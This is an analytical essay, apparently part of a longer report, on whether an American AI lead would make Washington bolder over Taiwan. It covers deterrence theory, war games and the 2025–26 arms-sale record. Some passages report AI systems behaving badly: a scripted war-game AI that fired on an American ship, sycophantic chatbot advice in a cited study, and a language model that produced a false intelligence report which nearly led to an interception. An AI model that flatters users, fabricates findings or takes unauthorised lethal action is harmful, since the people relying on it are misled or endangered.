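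*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a Taiwan war game with human players that involved an AI system. Stanford's Hoover Institution ran the game. Keating, a journalist, joined a team of congressional staffers and China specialists who played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. The crisis began when the United States sold Taiwan anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. China responded with huge military exercises, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. A Chinese commander then asked for permission to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

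The players turned the weapon system on but required a human to give the final order before it fired. A few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the crew. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Washington moved toward a formal alliance with Taipei. Keating reports that every group in the game kept the requirement for a human order, however dangerous the crisis became.

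Neither experiment shows that AI advice made human players bolder. Payne's games had no human players, and the AI in the Hoover game controlled ship defenses and gave no advice on strategy. The Hoover players were fairly cautious about the AI, but they still turned it on. The malfunction was scripted, so the game provides no evidence about how likely such a failure is. It does show how a crisis could grow through an accident that wasn't caused by either government's confidence.

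Experiments on ordinary decisions give some reason to doubt that AI advice would make a hawkish leader more hawkish, even though chatbots tend to flatter their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision and found that AI advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, even though the advice was sycophantic. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones but gave to charity much as they would have without advice. These results may not carry over to a president in a crisis, who has less time and far more at stake, and whose staff may already have used the same AI to write the briefing.

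That last problem has already come up. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials who trusted an AI-generated report came close to a confrontation with China that they would otherwise have had no reason to seek. This is not a case of overconfidence in an American lead, because the mistake was about the ship's cargo rather than who would win a war.

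## Whether superiority makes Washington bolder

The United States could become bolder over Taiwan without being overconfident. If AI reduced US losses in a war over the island and made the war easier to win, a president who judged this correctly would find some risks worth taking that earlier presidents had refused. How much bolder the president became would depend on the action being considered, because an arms sale, a change in Taiwan's status and a confrontation at sea carry very different risks of war.

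### How a lead changes the value of each move

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Each move brings Washington a gain if no war follows, but also a peacetime loss, such as lost trade, either way. A war would do the United States 100 units of harm without an AI lead and 60 with one, and the lead halves the chance that Beijing responds with force.

| Move | Gain | Peacetime cost | Chance of war without a lead | Chance of war with a lead | Net value without a lead | Net value with a lead |
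|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large arms package | 4 | 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 | 1.7 |
| Recognizing Taiwan as a state | 10 | 15 | 30% | 15% | −38 | −15.5 |
| Escorting ships through a blockade | 30 | 5 | 20% | 10% | −1 | 16 |

Without a lead, the escort has an 80 percent chance of bringing the gain of 30, for an expected gain of 24. Subtracting the peacetime loss of 5 and the expected loss from war, 20 percent of 100, leaves −1. With a lead, the expected gain rises to 27, the peacetime loss stays at 5, and the expected loss from war falls to 6, which leaves 16. Of the three moves, only the escort goes from a negative expected value to a positive one.

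The arms package was worth selling even without the lead, and the lead adds little to its value because a sale rarely risks war. The package's value depends much more on the peacetime cost. If Beijing raised that cost from 2 to 5 by threatening to cut off something American industry needs, the package would be worth −1.3 even with the lead. A lead could also reduce the gain from the sale if American forces could stop an invasion without Taiwan's own missiles, or increase it if AI makes cheap drones and missiles deadlier.

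In this example, recognizing Taiwan would be a mistake even if war were impossible, because the peacetime harm exceeds the gain. A president who valued recognition at 30 instead of 10 would recognize Taiwan with an AI lead (a net value of 1.5) but not without one (−24). A lead therefore makes a change in Taiwan's status more likely mainly under a president who already wants it.

Superiority should matter most in brinkmanship, which is also the hardest behavior to observe, because a president can order the navy to escort ships through a blockade only if China imposes one. If Beijing expects Washington to respond with an escort, it may never impose the blockade, and Washington's boldness would then have helped keep the peace.

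### Capability and the use of force

In a 1993 argument about Bosnia, Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the United Nations, asked General Colin Powell what the point was of having "this superb military" if the country could not use it. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he thought he would have an aneurysm.

In *A Very Sharp Sword* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham found that the United States used force more often when the president had more military capability available. Most earlier statistical studies had explained American uses of force by what might prompt them, such as crises abroad or a president's troubles at home, and Fordham added capability to those explanations.

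A government that expects to fight will arm beforehand, so military capability and the use of force could rise together even if having weapons didn't make leaders more willing to use them. This is less of a problem because major weapons take years to build and presidents mostly inherit them. It may be even less of a problem for AI, which American companies have developed largely for commercial reasons. But studies of the link between capability and force usually count naval deployments and shows of force along with wars, and most of these cases involve opponents far weaker than China.

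Nuno Monteiro, another political scientist, made a broader version of the argument in *Unrest Assured* (2011), which is about unipolarity, a world with only one great power. By his count, the United States had been at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. That period made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's time at war. By the same rough method, Korea and Vietnam took up about 13 of the 45 years of the Cold War, so the share of years spent at war roughly doubled after the Soviet Union collapsed. Monteiro's explanation is that no other state could check the United States, while smaller states that felt threatened by it had no strong ally and sometimes resisted anyway.

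Most of the 13 years of war Monteiro counts come from Afghanistan and Iraq, and the total might have been much lower without the attacks of September 11, 2001. None of the opponents had nuclear weapons. Monteiro's theory concerns wars between the sole great power and minor ones, and an AI lead would not turn China into a minor power. His count is better evidence that superiority frees Washington to fight weak states than that it would make Washington reckless toward Beijing.

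Mark Bell argued in *Beyond Emboldenment* (2015) that the word "emboldenment" covers too many kinds of behavior. He distinguished six ways a state's behavior might change after it acquires nuclear weapons. The examples in the last column apply his scheme to an American lead in AI.

| Change | Meaning | Possible American example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing disputes more belligerently | Threatening to fire on Chinese ships that exercise near Taiwan |
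| Expansion | Adopting wider aims | Recognizing Taiwan |
| Independence | Acting without an ally's support | Ignoring Japanese objections in a crisis |
| Bolstering | Strengthening an ally or partner | Selling Taiwan more weapons |
| Steadfastness | Refusing to back down when challenged | Escorting ships through a blockade |
| Compromise | Accepting less because one feels safer | Delaying an arms sale to get a deal with Beijing |

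Bell tested the scheme on Britain, comparing its foreign policy before and after it acquired deliverable nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s. Britain became more willing to act without American support, strengthened its commitments to weaker allies and stood firmer when others challenged its position. He did not find that it became more aggressive. Britain was a declining power trying to hold on to what it had, and the weapons helped it do that. A confident United States might use an AI lead differently, but the case suggests that new strength tends to help a government do what it already wanted.

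### Did nuclear superiority win crises?

Nuclear weapons also offer a test of whether an advantage helps in brinkmanship. Matthew Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that it does. In a crisis, each side raises the danger of war until the other gives way, and he reasoned that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can tolerate more danger. An AI lead would work the same way if it reduced what the United States stood to lose in such a war.

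Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair twice, once from each side, for 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its goals about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the state with fewer.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue. They studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an adversary to change its behavior or give something up. About a fifth of the threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with about a third of those by other states, and a larger arsenal did not make success more likely. In their view, a nuclear threat made to gain something is hard to believe because carrying it out would do the attacker more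 harm than the gain is worth.

The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Kroenig's measure includes crises in which the winner only kept what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful demands for change. Superiority could therefore help a state stand firm without helping it extract concessions. Kroenig's sample is also small, and observations from the same crisis are not independent. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but many involve threats against states without nuclear weapons, so those cases are a poor comparison for China.

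The distinction between standing firm and forcing a change could affect how Washington responds to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Demanding that China lift the blockade would be an attempt to force a change. If US warships instead escorted ships through it, Beijing would have to decide whether to fire, and Washington would only need to deter it from doing so. Superiority is more likely to help with deterrence, so a president with an AI lead would have some reason to choose escorts over an ultimatum.

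Neither study tests whether superior states start more crises. The American record toward China is a little reassuring on that question. The United States has had the larger nuclear arsenal since China's first test in 1964, and in early 2025 it had about 3,700 warheads to China's 600. In that time it withdrew recognition from Taiwan, ended their defense treaty and withheld weapons from Taiwan several times.

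### Letting Taiwan run the risk

A president could also be bold at Taiwan's expense, which is called reverse moral hazard. Songying Fang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed the idea in a paper for a workshop at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy on February 13, 2026 (proceedings in Xu and Chow 2026, *CAG Workshop on "Rethinking Alliance Politics in Asia"*).

Fang had earlier helped build a model in which a powerful ally restrains a weaker one through consultation. The United States had good reason to restrain its allies when it profited from stable trade and the existing order in Asia. If Washington now thinks that order lets China grow too strong, it may accept more frequent crises to change it, and prefer that partners near China face most of the danger.

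Even without orders from Washington, a dependent ally may take a harder line than it would have chosen for itself. It watches for signs such as encouraging speeches, visible military cooperation or the lack of a warning when tension rises, and may conclude that caution would look like disloyalty. Fang applies the term only when the ally would have preferred to avoid the confrontation. If the ally wanted the confrontation anyway, Washington has merely given it an opportunity.

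In a hypothetical case, Washington proposes a provocative joint exercise. The exercise is worth 6 to the United States and 2 to Taiwan, but it carries a 10 percent chance of a war in which the United States would lose 30 and Taiwan 60. On average, Washington gains 3 and Taipei loses 4. But if Taipei believes that refusing would lose it 5 in American goodwill, it agrees, even though the two together lose 1. If an AI lead cut the American loss from war to 10 and left Taiwan's unchanged, the highest chance of war that Washington would accept would rise from 20 to 60 percent.

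Fang herself, however, attributes the shift to eroding American superiority. She argues that direct conflict with China has become so dangerous that Washington prefers to work through partners. If she is right, a lead that restored American dominance should make Washington work through partners less. Her evidence that the United States has lost its technological edge is a 2023 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which put China ahead in 37 of 44 critical fields. That study measured influential research papers, which are weak evidence of who has the best AI models or the best-equipped forces.

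The two accounts are compatible because they assume different losses. If an AI lead let the United States win quickly, it would have less need for partners to take risks on its behalf. If the lead protected American crews but left Taiwan's cities within range of Chinese missiles, it would widen the gap between American and Taiwanese losses. The second case seems more plausible for the near future, since drones can replace sailors but Taiwan's cities would remain in range.

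Iain Henry of the Australian National University, one of the discussants, asked how anyone would recognize reverse moral hazard. Governments make many of the relevant arrangements in private. During the Cold War, for example, Japan secretly allowed American forces to use bases in certain emergencies. Henry also thought the term invited competing definitions, and definitions did differ at the workshop. His own paper applied it to Australia, a smaller ally whose bases might encourage the United States to act more aggressively.

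Fang accepted that outsiders cannot see internal deliberations, so she proposed to judge allies by their behavior, specifically whether they take on more risk in line with American aims. But outsiders cannot tell from behavior alone whether an ally was reluctant, so the hardest part of her definition remains untested. If Taipei buys more missiles, it may be yielding to Washington or may simply fear an invasion. Brian Blankenship of the University of Miami made a similar complaint about ordinary moral hazard, for which researchers have few agreed indicators beyond starting wars and neglecting defense.

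Other participants questioned how well the mechanism works. Jiyoung Ko of Korea University recalled that South Korea accepted an American missile defense system, suffered severe Chinese economic retaliation and got no American help against it. The loss was $7.5 billion or more, according to Fang's paper. Allies who remember this may ignore the next hint from Washington. Kei Koga of Nanyang Technological University noted that analysts disagree about whether the United States has become more belligerent, since some see the second Trump administration as more interested in spheres of influence.

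American pressure on allies to spend more on defense seems to be weaker evidence of reverse moral hazard than several speakers in Xu and Chow's record took it to be. ABC News' *Taiwan watching closely as Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reports that Trump has pressed Taiwan to spend far more, and that President Lai has promised to reach 5 percent of national income by 2030. A better-armed Taiwan costs the United States less to protect, but it may also be safer. Such pressure shifts costs to Taiwan, and it becomes reverse moral hazard only if Washington also pushes Taipei toward a confrontation.

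### What Washington did while it led in AI

American laboratories led in AI throughout 2025 and 2026, so the second Trump administration's conduct offers a partial test. On February 13, 2025, the State Department removed the sentence "we do not support Taiwan independence" from a fact sheet on its website. The edit looked like a small step toward a change in Taiwan's status. Beijing protested, and the department called the edit routine.

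The edit is poor evidence that AI made anyone bolder. The Biden administration deleted the same sentence in May 2022 and restored it within weeks, well before most politicians thought much about AI. The 2025 edit also came just after confidence in the American lead had fallen. In late January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model good enough to cause a sharp drop in American technology shares, and Trump called it a wake-up call.

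In the summer of 2025 Washington was cautious. The *Financial Times* reported that the administration had refused to let Lai stop in New York on his way to Latin America, a courtesy that had greatly helped Chen Shui-bian in 2003. The *Washington Post* reported that Trump had declined to approve more than $400 million in military aid to Taiwan while he sought a trade deal with Beijing.

The $11 billion arms package of December 2025 included 82 rocket launchers, 420 longer-range missiles, 60 self-propelled howitzers and about $1 billion worth of drones. The Biden administration's sales had totaled $8.4 billion over four years. Taiwan had bought the same types of launchers and missiles before, so the package gave it more weapons but not much new reach. Biden sold less but said repeatedly that he would defend the island, which Trump has avoided saying. If a lead in technology made presidents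 bolder in general, their sales and promises would probably have risen together.

A second package, worth about $14 billion, was already under way. Congress informally cleared it in January 2026, according to *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, a November analysis by the German Marshall Fund. The administration then had to notify Congress formally, but did not. Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and said afterwards that he was undecided, Blanchard and Lee (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*. He called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" and said he had discussed them with Xi "in great detail".

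Over the following months there were several signs that the arms sale might go ahead, but no decision. In June Trump told reporters "We're looking at that" and suggested he would talk to Lai about it, according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). No sitting American president is known to have spoken directly with a president of Taiwan since 1979, so the call would have been bolder than the sale. In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, expected the package to reach Congress soon and said relations with Beijing would not affect it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026).

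Xi visited the White House on September 24. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the two governments started a dialogue on AI at the summit but left Taiwan unresolved. Xi urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", but Trump did not adopt the phrase, according to the German Marshall Fund's analysts. The arms package was still on hold five days later, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be* (2026) reported that in early October Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, said he had not heard of any American plan to divide the package into smaller sales.

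Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi warned that the wrong choice on Taiwan could bring "great turbulence". According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, wording his State Department had deleted 21 months earlier.

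The package's status appears unchanged at the start of December 2026. Congress has informally approved it, but the president has not yet approved it, and no formal notification is on record. He was due to see Xi again at the G20 meeting in December, which gave him another reason to wait.

### Why the second package stalled

*The long shadow of delay* (The Washington Times, 2026) reports that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, publicly attributes the pause to the war in Iran. Munitions are scarce, but notifying Congress of a sale does not take missiles out of American stocks, and Taiwan often waits years for weapons after a sale goes through. The administration could have sent the notification and scheduled the deliveries for later. Trump's remark about a negotiating chip also suggests that the shortage is not the only reason for the pause.

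Trade is a better explanation. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and data centers, and in 2025 it restricted exports until Washington made concessions on tariffs. Rupert Hammond-Chambers heads the US-Taiwan Business Council, which represents companies that trade with the island, including arms makers. In *The Ongoing Taiwan Arms Sales Freeze*, he writes that people around Trump are persuading him to shut down dealings with Taiwan for fear of losing these supplies. He also blames a "tyranny of the calendar", in which there is always another meeting with Xi to protect. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) also expected the meetings to lead to a delay.

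Fear over rare earths cannot be the only reason, because China had the same power over supplies in December 2025, when the $11 billion package went through. The new factor was the prospect of several summits in one year, which the president wanted to succeed. In the earlier calculation, worse peacetime consequences for Washington were enough to stop an arms sale even with an AI lead, and that seems close to what happened.

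The president's preferences also matter. Trump has long complained about the cost of defending distant partners and likes to bargain with other leaders in person. Jonathan Chu, a participant in the Singapore workshop, argued that policy swings more widely as power concentrates in one leader, because fewer institutions filter that leader's impulses. If so, the next president could treat the same AI lead very differently, and two years under Trump are limited evidence of how Washington would act.

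Perhaps the lead did not embolden Washington because it was not yet a military lead. A president whose advisers told him that AI could sink a Chinese fleet might behave differently from one who knows only that American companies have the best AI models. The record of 2025 and 2026 doesn't rule this out, but it does show that a lead in AI models is not enough to embolden Washington, even when the president boasts about it.

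Washington was firm about AI chips during these months, and more willing to annoy Beijing over the US lead in AI than over Taiwan. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the truce with Beijing, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the chip dispute as unresolved.

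Washington also paused arms sales to Taiwan when its military superiority over China was far greater than it is now. The German Marshall Fund counts the current disruption as the fourth major one in 21 years, after those of 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) reported that some officials in the second Bush administration held back because they feared that weapons would embolden Chen Shui-bian. There are counterexamples. Washington sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, just after the Gulf War, and made its large offer of 2001 when no rival came close to it in military power. But the record sale of 2025 came after the military balance had moved toward China for decades. Arms sales seem to follow Taiwan's needs, American elections and relations with Beijing more closely than they follow American superiority.

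All this is still a weak test of the larger fear. Suppose a reader considers two cases equally likely. In the first, an AI lead has no effect, and the chance of an American or Taiwanese move bold enough to risk war stays at 5 percent a year. In the second, the lead raises that chance to 13 percent. The probability of two years without such a move is 90 percent in the first case and 76 percent in the second, so two quiet years should lower the reader's estimate of the second case only from 50 to about 46 percent. Washington also faced no blockade or other major crisis that could have shown whether it had become readier for brinkmanship.

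The stalled arms package may even have made Beijing bolder. In *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the pause will embolden China and weaken deterrence. Analysts at the German Marshall Fund think Beijing now believes it has a say in the timing of sales.

### If the lead makes Taiwan matter less

An AI lead might also reduce Washington's interest in Taiwan. Much of the island's importance to Americans comes from its chip factories, and the United States is trying to move part of that production home. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, announced in 2025 that it would invest $165 billion in Arizona. That September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the two countries each make half of the chips America needs, and Taipei refused.

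Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, said the United States should defend Taiwan until it no longer depended on Taiwanese semiconductors, which he promised for 2028, and that the American commitment would change after that. Few other American politicians have said this so bluntly. The argument leaves out Taiwan's location, its democracy and how the island's fall would affect Japan's trust in American promises.

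In the earlier example of American help, a fall in Taiwan's value to Washington from 50 to about 31 canceled the lead's entire effect. Moving only part of the chip production would cancel less of it. Suppose chips account for 20 of the 50, and half of the production that Americans need moves to the United States. Taiwan's value then falls to 40 and the chance of help falls from 80 to 64 percent, still above the 50 percent without a lead.

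Moving chip production to the United States will take years. By September 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments since 2020, according to a Focus Taiwan headline. That is roughly a quarter of what the company has announced. The most advanced production remains in Taiwan for now, so the United States will probably still need the island during the years when its AI lead is most valuable.

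A United States that made its own chips would not necessarily be more cautious. The fear of losing Taiwan's factories now helps deter Americans from risking a war, and that fear would fade along with their interest in the island. Washington would gain less from defending Taiwan, but it could gain as much as before from using Taiwan to put pressure on China. A president might then encourage Taipei to take risks but decide, once fighting began, that the island was not worth a war.

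## Provocation: why Beijing might fight even from behind

If American AI makes China less likely to win a war over Taiwan, Beijing should tolerate more provocation than before. For example, an arms sale that once risked starting a war should now lead only to a protest.

Beijing might attack even from a weaker position, because it compares war with the peace available to it, and a bold move by Washington or Taipei can make that peace worse. Suppose Chinese leaders value the present arrangement at 0 and a war at −30, and a US lead in AI lowers the value of war to −45. They would tolerate a visit by an American official that they valued at −3. If Taiwan declared independence, other countries recognized it and Chinese leaders valued the result at −60, they would fight despite their poor prospects. They would accept the declaration too if the lead were large enough to push the value of war below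 −60. A lead thus protects Washington and Taipei up to some level of boldness, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows that level.

### Provocation, pretext and fear

A provocation is an act short of an attack that leads the other side to use force when it would otherwise have held back. A pretext looks similar, but the attacker has already decided to fight and only wants an excuse. Beijing could also attack without being provoked, because it fears what American AI will soon be able to do.

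| Cause of the war | What Washington or Taipei does | Why Beijing attacks | Would caution over Taiwan have prevented the war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation | Washington recognizes Taiwan | To undo the recognition or stop others from following | Yes |
| Pretext | Washington sells Taiwan missiles | It had already decided to attack | No, though the war might have started later |
| Fear of the lead | Nothing new | It expects to be too weak to fight in a few years | Probably not |

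Only a war caused by provocation would support the argument about emboldenment. Outsiders would have trouble identifying the cause, because Chinese officials would call any war over Taiwan a response to provocation, whatever its cause.

### The commitment problem

Because of the commitment problem, a state that expects to become weaker may fight now even though both sides would prefer a deal. Its rival can offer generous terms but will have less reason to honor them later.

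Suppose control of Taiwan is worth 10 a year to Beijing for the next ten years, or 100 in all. Beijing has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, and the war would do it 10 in damage, so it expects a net gain of 40 from attacking. Next year, AI will cut its chance of winning to 10 percent. Control for the remaining nine years would then be worth 90, so a war would bring Beijing 9 on average, less than the 10 in damage. Its threat to fight would no longer be credible and would win it no concessions. The most Beijing can get by waiting is therefore one year of concessions as valuable as full control, which is 10, so it attacks now for the expected 40.

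Concessions worth 5 a year for ten years would leave both sides better off than a war. Beijing would receive 50, more than it expects from a war, and Washington and Taipei would avoid the harm of fighting one. But from the second year on, Beijing could not punish them for stopping, so it has no reason to believe the concessions would continue.

If Beijing's chance of winning today is only 15 percent, it expects 5 from fighting and waits, even though its chances are about to get worse. With these values, it attacks only if today's chance is above 20 percent. The commitment problem therefore better explains why China would attack while it is falling behind than why it would attack once it is far behind. The danger would be greatest when Beijing could see the American lead coming but US forces had not yet turned it into working equipment.

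Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 resembles the first version of the example. Japanese leaders knew American industry was much larger than their own. Washington had cut off their oil that summer, and they expected to run short within about two years while American shipyards built a far bigger fleet. Some doubted they could win a long war but thought their chances would only get worse if they waited.

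The example probably exaggerates Beijing's reason to attack, because it assumes that Beijing can gain something in Taiwan only through military threats. If trade and friendly politicians brought Beijing 4 a year in the example's last nine years, waiting would be worth 46, and Beijing would wait. Templeman thinks Beijing still has hopes of such gains. The DPP lost its majority in the legislature in 2024, the KMT has recovered from its low point in 2020, and the youngest adults seem less supportive of independence than their elders. War would also put at risk part of China's trade surplus, which was $1.2 trillion in 2025.

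An attack on Taiwan would also not destroy the American AI program, although it would cut off most of the program's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program, and a strike on its data centers would mean war between nuclear powers. They find it hard to imagine either country starting such a war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a preventive attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

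A bold move can also create a commitment problem. Because deliveries to Taiwan are so slow, Beijing can see from a large arms package that its chances will decline and still have time to act first. Kavanagh (2026) cites a report that put the backlog of undelivered arms at more than $20 billion in December 2025. But Washington has announced such sales for decades without setting off an attack, so Beijing probably expects only a small decline from any one of them.

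### Legitimacy, losses and small steps

The Communist Party has told the Chinese public for decades that unification is certain. A leader who let Taiwan go might lose power, so he might fight a war that was bad for the country if it improved his chance of staying in office. Suppose he would have a 60 percent chance of losing power if he accepted Taiwan's independence, 70 percent if he fought and lost, and 5 percent if he fought and won. With a 20 percent chance of victory, fighting would leave him with a 57 percent chance of losing power, slightly less than if he gave in. He would accept independence only if his chance of victory fell below about 15 percent.

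The result depends on defeat being only a little worse for him than giving in. If giving in carried a 40 percent chance of losing power, he would need a 46 percent chance of victory before he fought. Defeat can be very dangerous for a dictator. Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, partly to revive its popularity at home, and President Leopoldo Galtieri lost power within days of Argentina's surrender. He had not expected the British to fight, so he is a poor example of a leader who knowingly took on a stronger enemy.

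People also tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. Ninety-two percent took the gamble, although it was worse on average. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000. If Chinese leaders regarded Taiwan's formal independence as a certain loss, they might similarly choose a war they would probably lose.

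This would explain why Beijing has lived with Taiwan's autonomy for 75 years yet threatens war over a declaration of independence, since it would see continued autonomy as a gain not yet made and a declaration as a loss. But the Communist Party's concern for its legitimacy would lead to the same behavior, so that record is not evidence for one explanation over the other. The experiment also involved hypothetical sums of money, whereas a leader who must send soldiers to die has advisers and time to reconsider.

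Finally, Beijing might fight over a small step because it expects more to follow. In the earlier example, sixteen visits or name changes that Beijing valued at −3 each would add up to −48, worse than a war at −45. A government that foresaw this might respond harshly to the second or third. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, says Beijing most wants to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation. It warns that military power that seems to threaten such an interest can make an adversary more likely to strike first. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) argues that China's leaders now expect fewer benefits from restraint, partly because Taiwanese politics has shifted. It considers an invasion likely within ten years.

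Beijing has nevertheless tolerated a long series of arms sales, visits and presidential stopovers. It can respond, for example by persuading Taiwan's remaining diplomatic partners to switch recognition, so it need not see every American step as a permanent loss.

Being weaker could itself give Beijing a reason to attack first in a crisis. Stares and Sacks point out that Washington would want to move its exposed ships and aircraft out of danger at the first sign of trouble, before deciding whether to fight. Chinese planners would almost certainly take this as preparation for intervention, and might strike while those forces were still within easy reach. A president who thought the United States was far ahead might order such precautions early without expecting Beijing to respond with missiles.

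### The case that caution invites attack

In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, a chapter of *The Boiling Moat*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) reject most of this reasoning. Both worked on China policy in Trump's first White House. They call the idea that Taiwan might provoke a war by strengthening its defenses a "misconception" and say Beijing encourages it so that politicians in Taipei, Tokyo and Washington will hesitate.

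Pottinger and Turpin, following Blainey, argue that leaders start wars when they are optimistic about the result. An accident or insult may give a government an excuse for war, but it does not make war attractive. An American plane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, yet neither brought the countries close to war. Pottinger and Turpin think Xi will attack if he expects a quick and easy victory, and that American timidity makes him more likely to expect one.

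Their main example is Ukraine. Washington held back weapons for years after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and in mid-2021 it froze a shipment before a summit between Biden and Vladimir Putin. Putin launched his full-scale invasion the following February. They argue that peace has lasted in the Taiwan Strait largely because China was weak until the end of the 20th century. They want the United States to regain the means to win decisively and to show Beijing that it has them. By their reasoning, an AI lead that did this would make war less likely.

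Pottinger and Turpin are probably right that weapons for Taiwan seldom provoke an attack. Their Ukrainian example is less convincing, because they infer Putin's view from what he did next, and nobody knows how much the frozen shipment influenced him. He had many other reasons to think Ukraine would collapse.

Their argument also applies better to Taiwan's strength than to America's. They accept that states sometimes attack to stop a rival from becoming dangerous, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But they find this motive less believable when the attacker is much stronger than its target and has little to fear from it. China has that advantage over Taiwan, whose defense budget is about a tenth of China's, but it would have more to fear from a United States whose AI might one day find Chinese missile launchers and submarines.

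Pottinger and Turpin also concede that Beijing wants assurances that Taiwan will not declare independence, so they do not show that a change in status would be safe. They further concede that China's economic problems might lead it to use its military advantages while it still has them, which is the commitment problem with a different cause.

The Korean War fits both sides of the dispute. In late 1950, as American forces approached the Chinese border, Mao sent troops against the United States, a far stronger country with nuclear weapons. Pottinger and Turpin attribute the size of his losses to his optimism that he could push the Americans off the peninsula. But he also feared a permanent American army next to China's industrial northeast. Beijing probably needed both fear and some hope of success to enter the war.

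### When a stronger threat is a weaker promise

*Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (Glaser, Weiss and Christensen, *Foreign Affairs*, November 2023) takes the opposing view. It supports arming Taiwan and strengthening US forces in the region, but argues that a threat deters only if it comes with an assurance, a credible signal that the other side will not be harmed if it holds back. It quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it implies "And if you stop, I won't." If Beijing believed that holding back would end any chance of unification, more American firepower might fail to prevent a war.

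They add that military power makes threats more believable and assurances less so. An AI lead could therefore make Beijing more afraid of war while also making it trust peace less. In the earlier example, without a US lead, war is worth −30 to Beijing. Suppose Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that, if it holds back, Washington will use that restraint to make Taiwan's separation permanent, an outcome Beijing values at −60. Holding back is then worth −24, so Beijing does not attack. With the lead, war is worth −45. If the lead also raises the suspected chance of permanent separation to 80 percent, holding back is worth −48 and Beijing attacks. At 70 percent, holding back would be worth −42 and Beijing would not attack.

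This explains why Beijing might attack even when it knows it is weaker, but it requires a large rise in suspicion, which bold moves could cause. Glaser and her co-authors say that Biden's promises to defend Taiwan, and a Pentagon official's description of the island as a "critical node" in the Western Pacific, made Beijing doubt that Washington would accept even peaceful unification. They also criticize Beijing for dropping, by 2022, its 1993 promise not to station troops in Taiwan after unification.

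Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), replying in *Scared Strait*, agree that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats. They object mainly to the claim that the three governments are in a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures frighten the others. If Beijing wants to rule Taiwan whatever Washington intends, reassurance can't remove its motive for war. But reassurance could still make waiting look better than fighting, so the objection weakens the argument of Glaser and her colleagues without defeating it.

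Templeman describes the dispute as coercive bargaining, in which both governments try to influence what the other believes about their strength and intentions. Beijing gains by exaggerating how urgently it wants unification and how much hardship it would accept to get it. A Chinese warning that an arms sale could lead to war might therefore be sincere or a bluff meant to stop the sale. Templeman thinks neither country wants to go to war to change the status quo.

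He judges whether a move is safe by its purpose. He considers arms sales and military training useful because they show Beijing that it can't take Taiwan by force. He thinks visits by senior officials, acts of Congress that support independence and showy stopovers by Taiwan's presidents do little for the island's defense and make Beijing doubt that Washington would accept a peaceful and voluntary unification. He is close to Pottinger and Turpin on weapons and to Glaser and her co-authors on status. Arms transfers therefore seem the least likely of the three kinds of bold move to cause a war.

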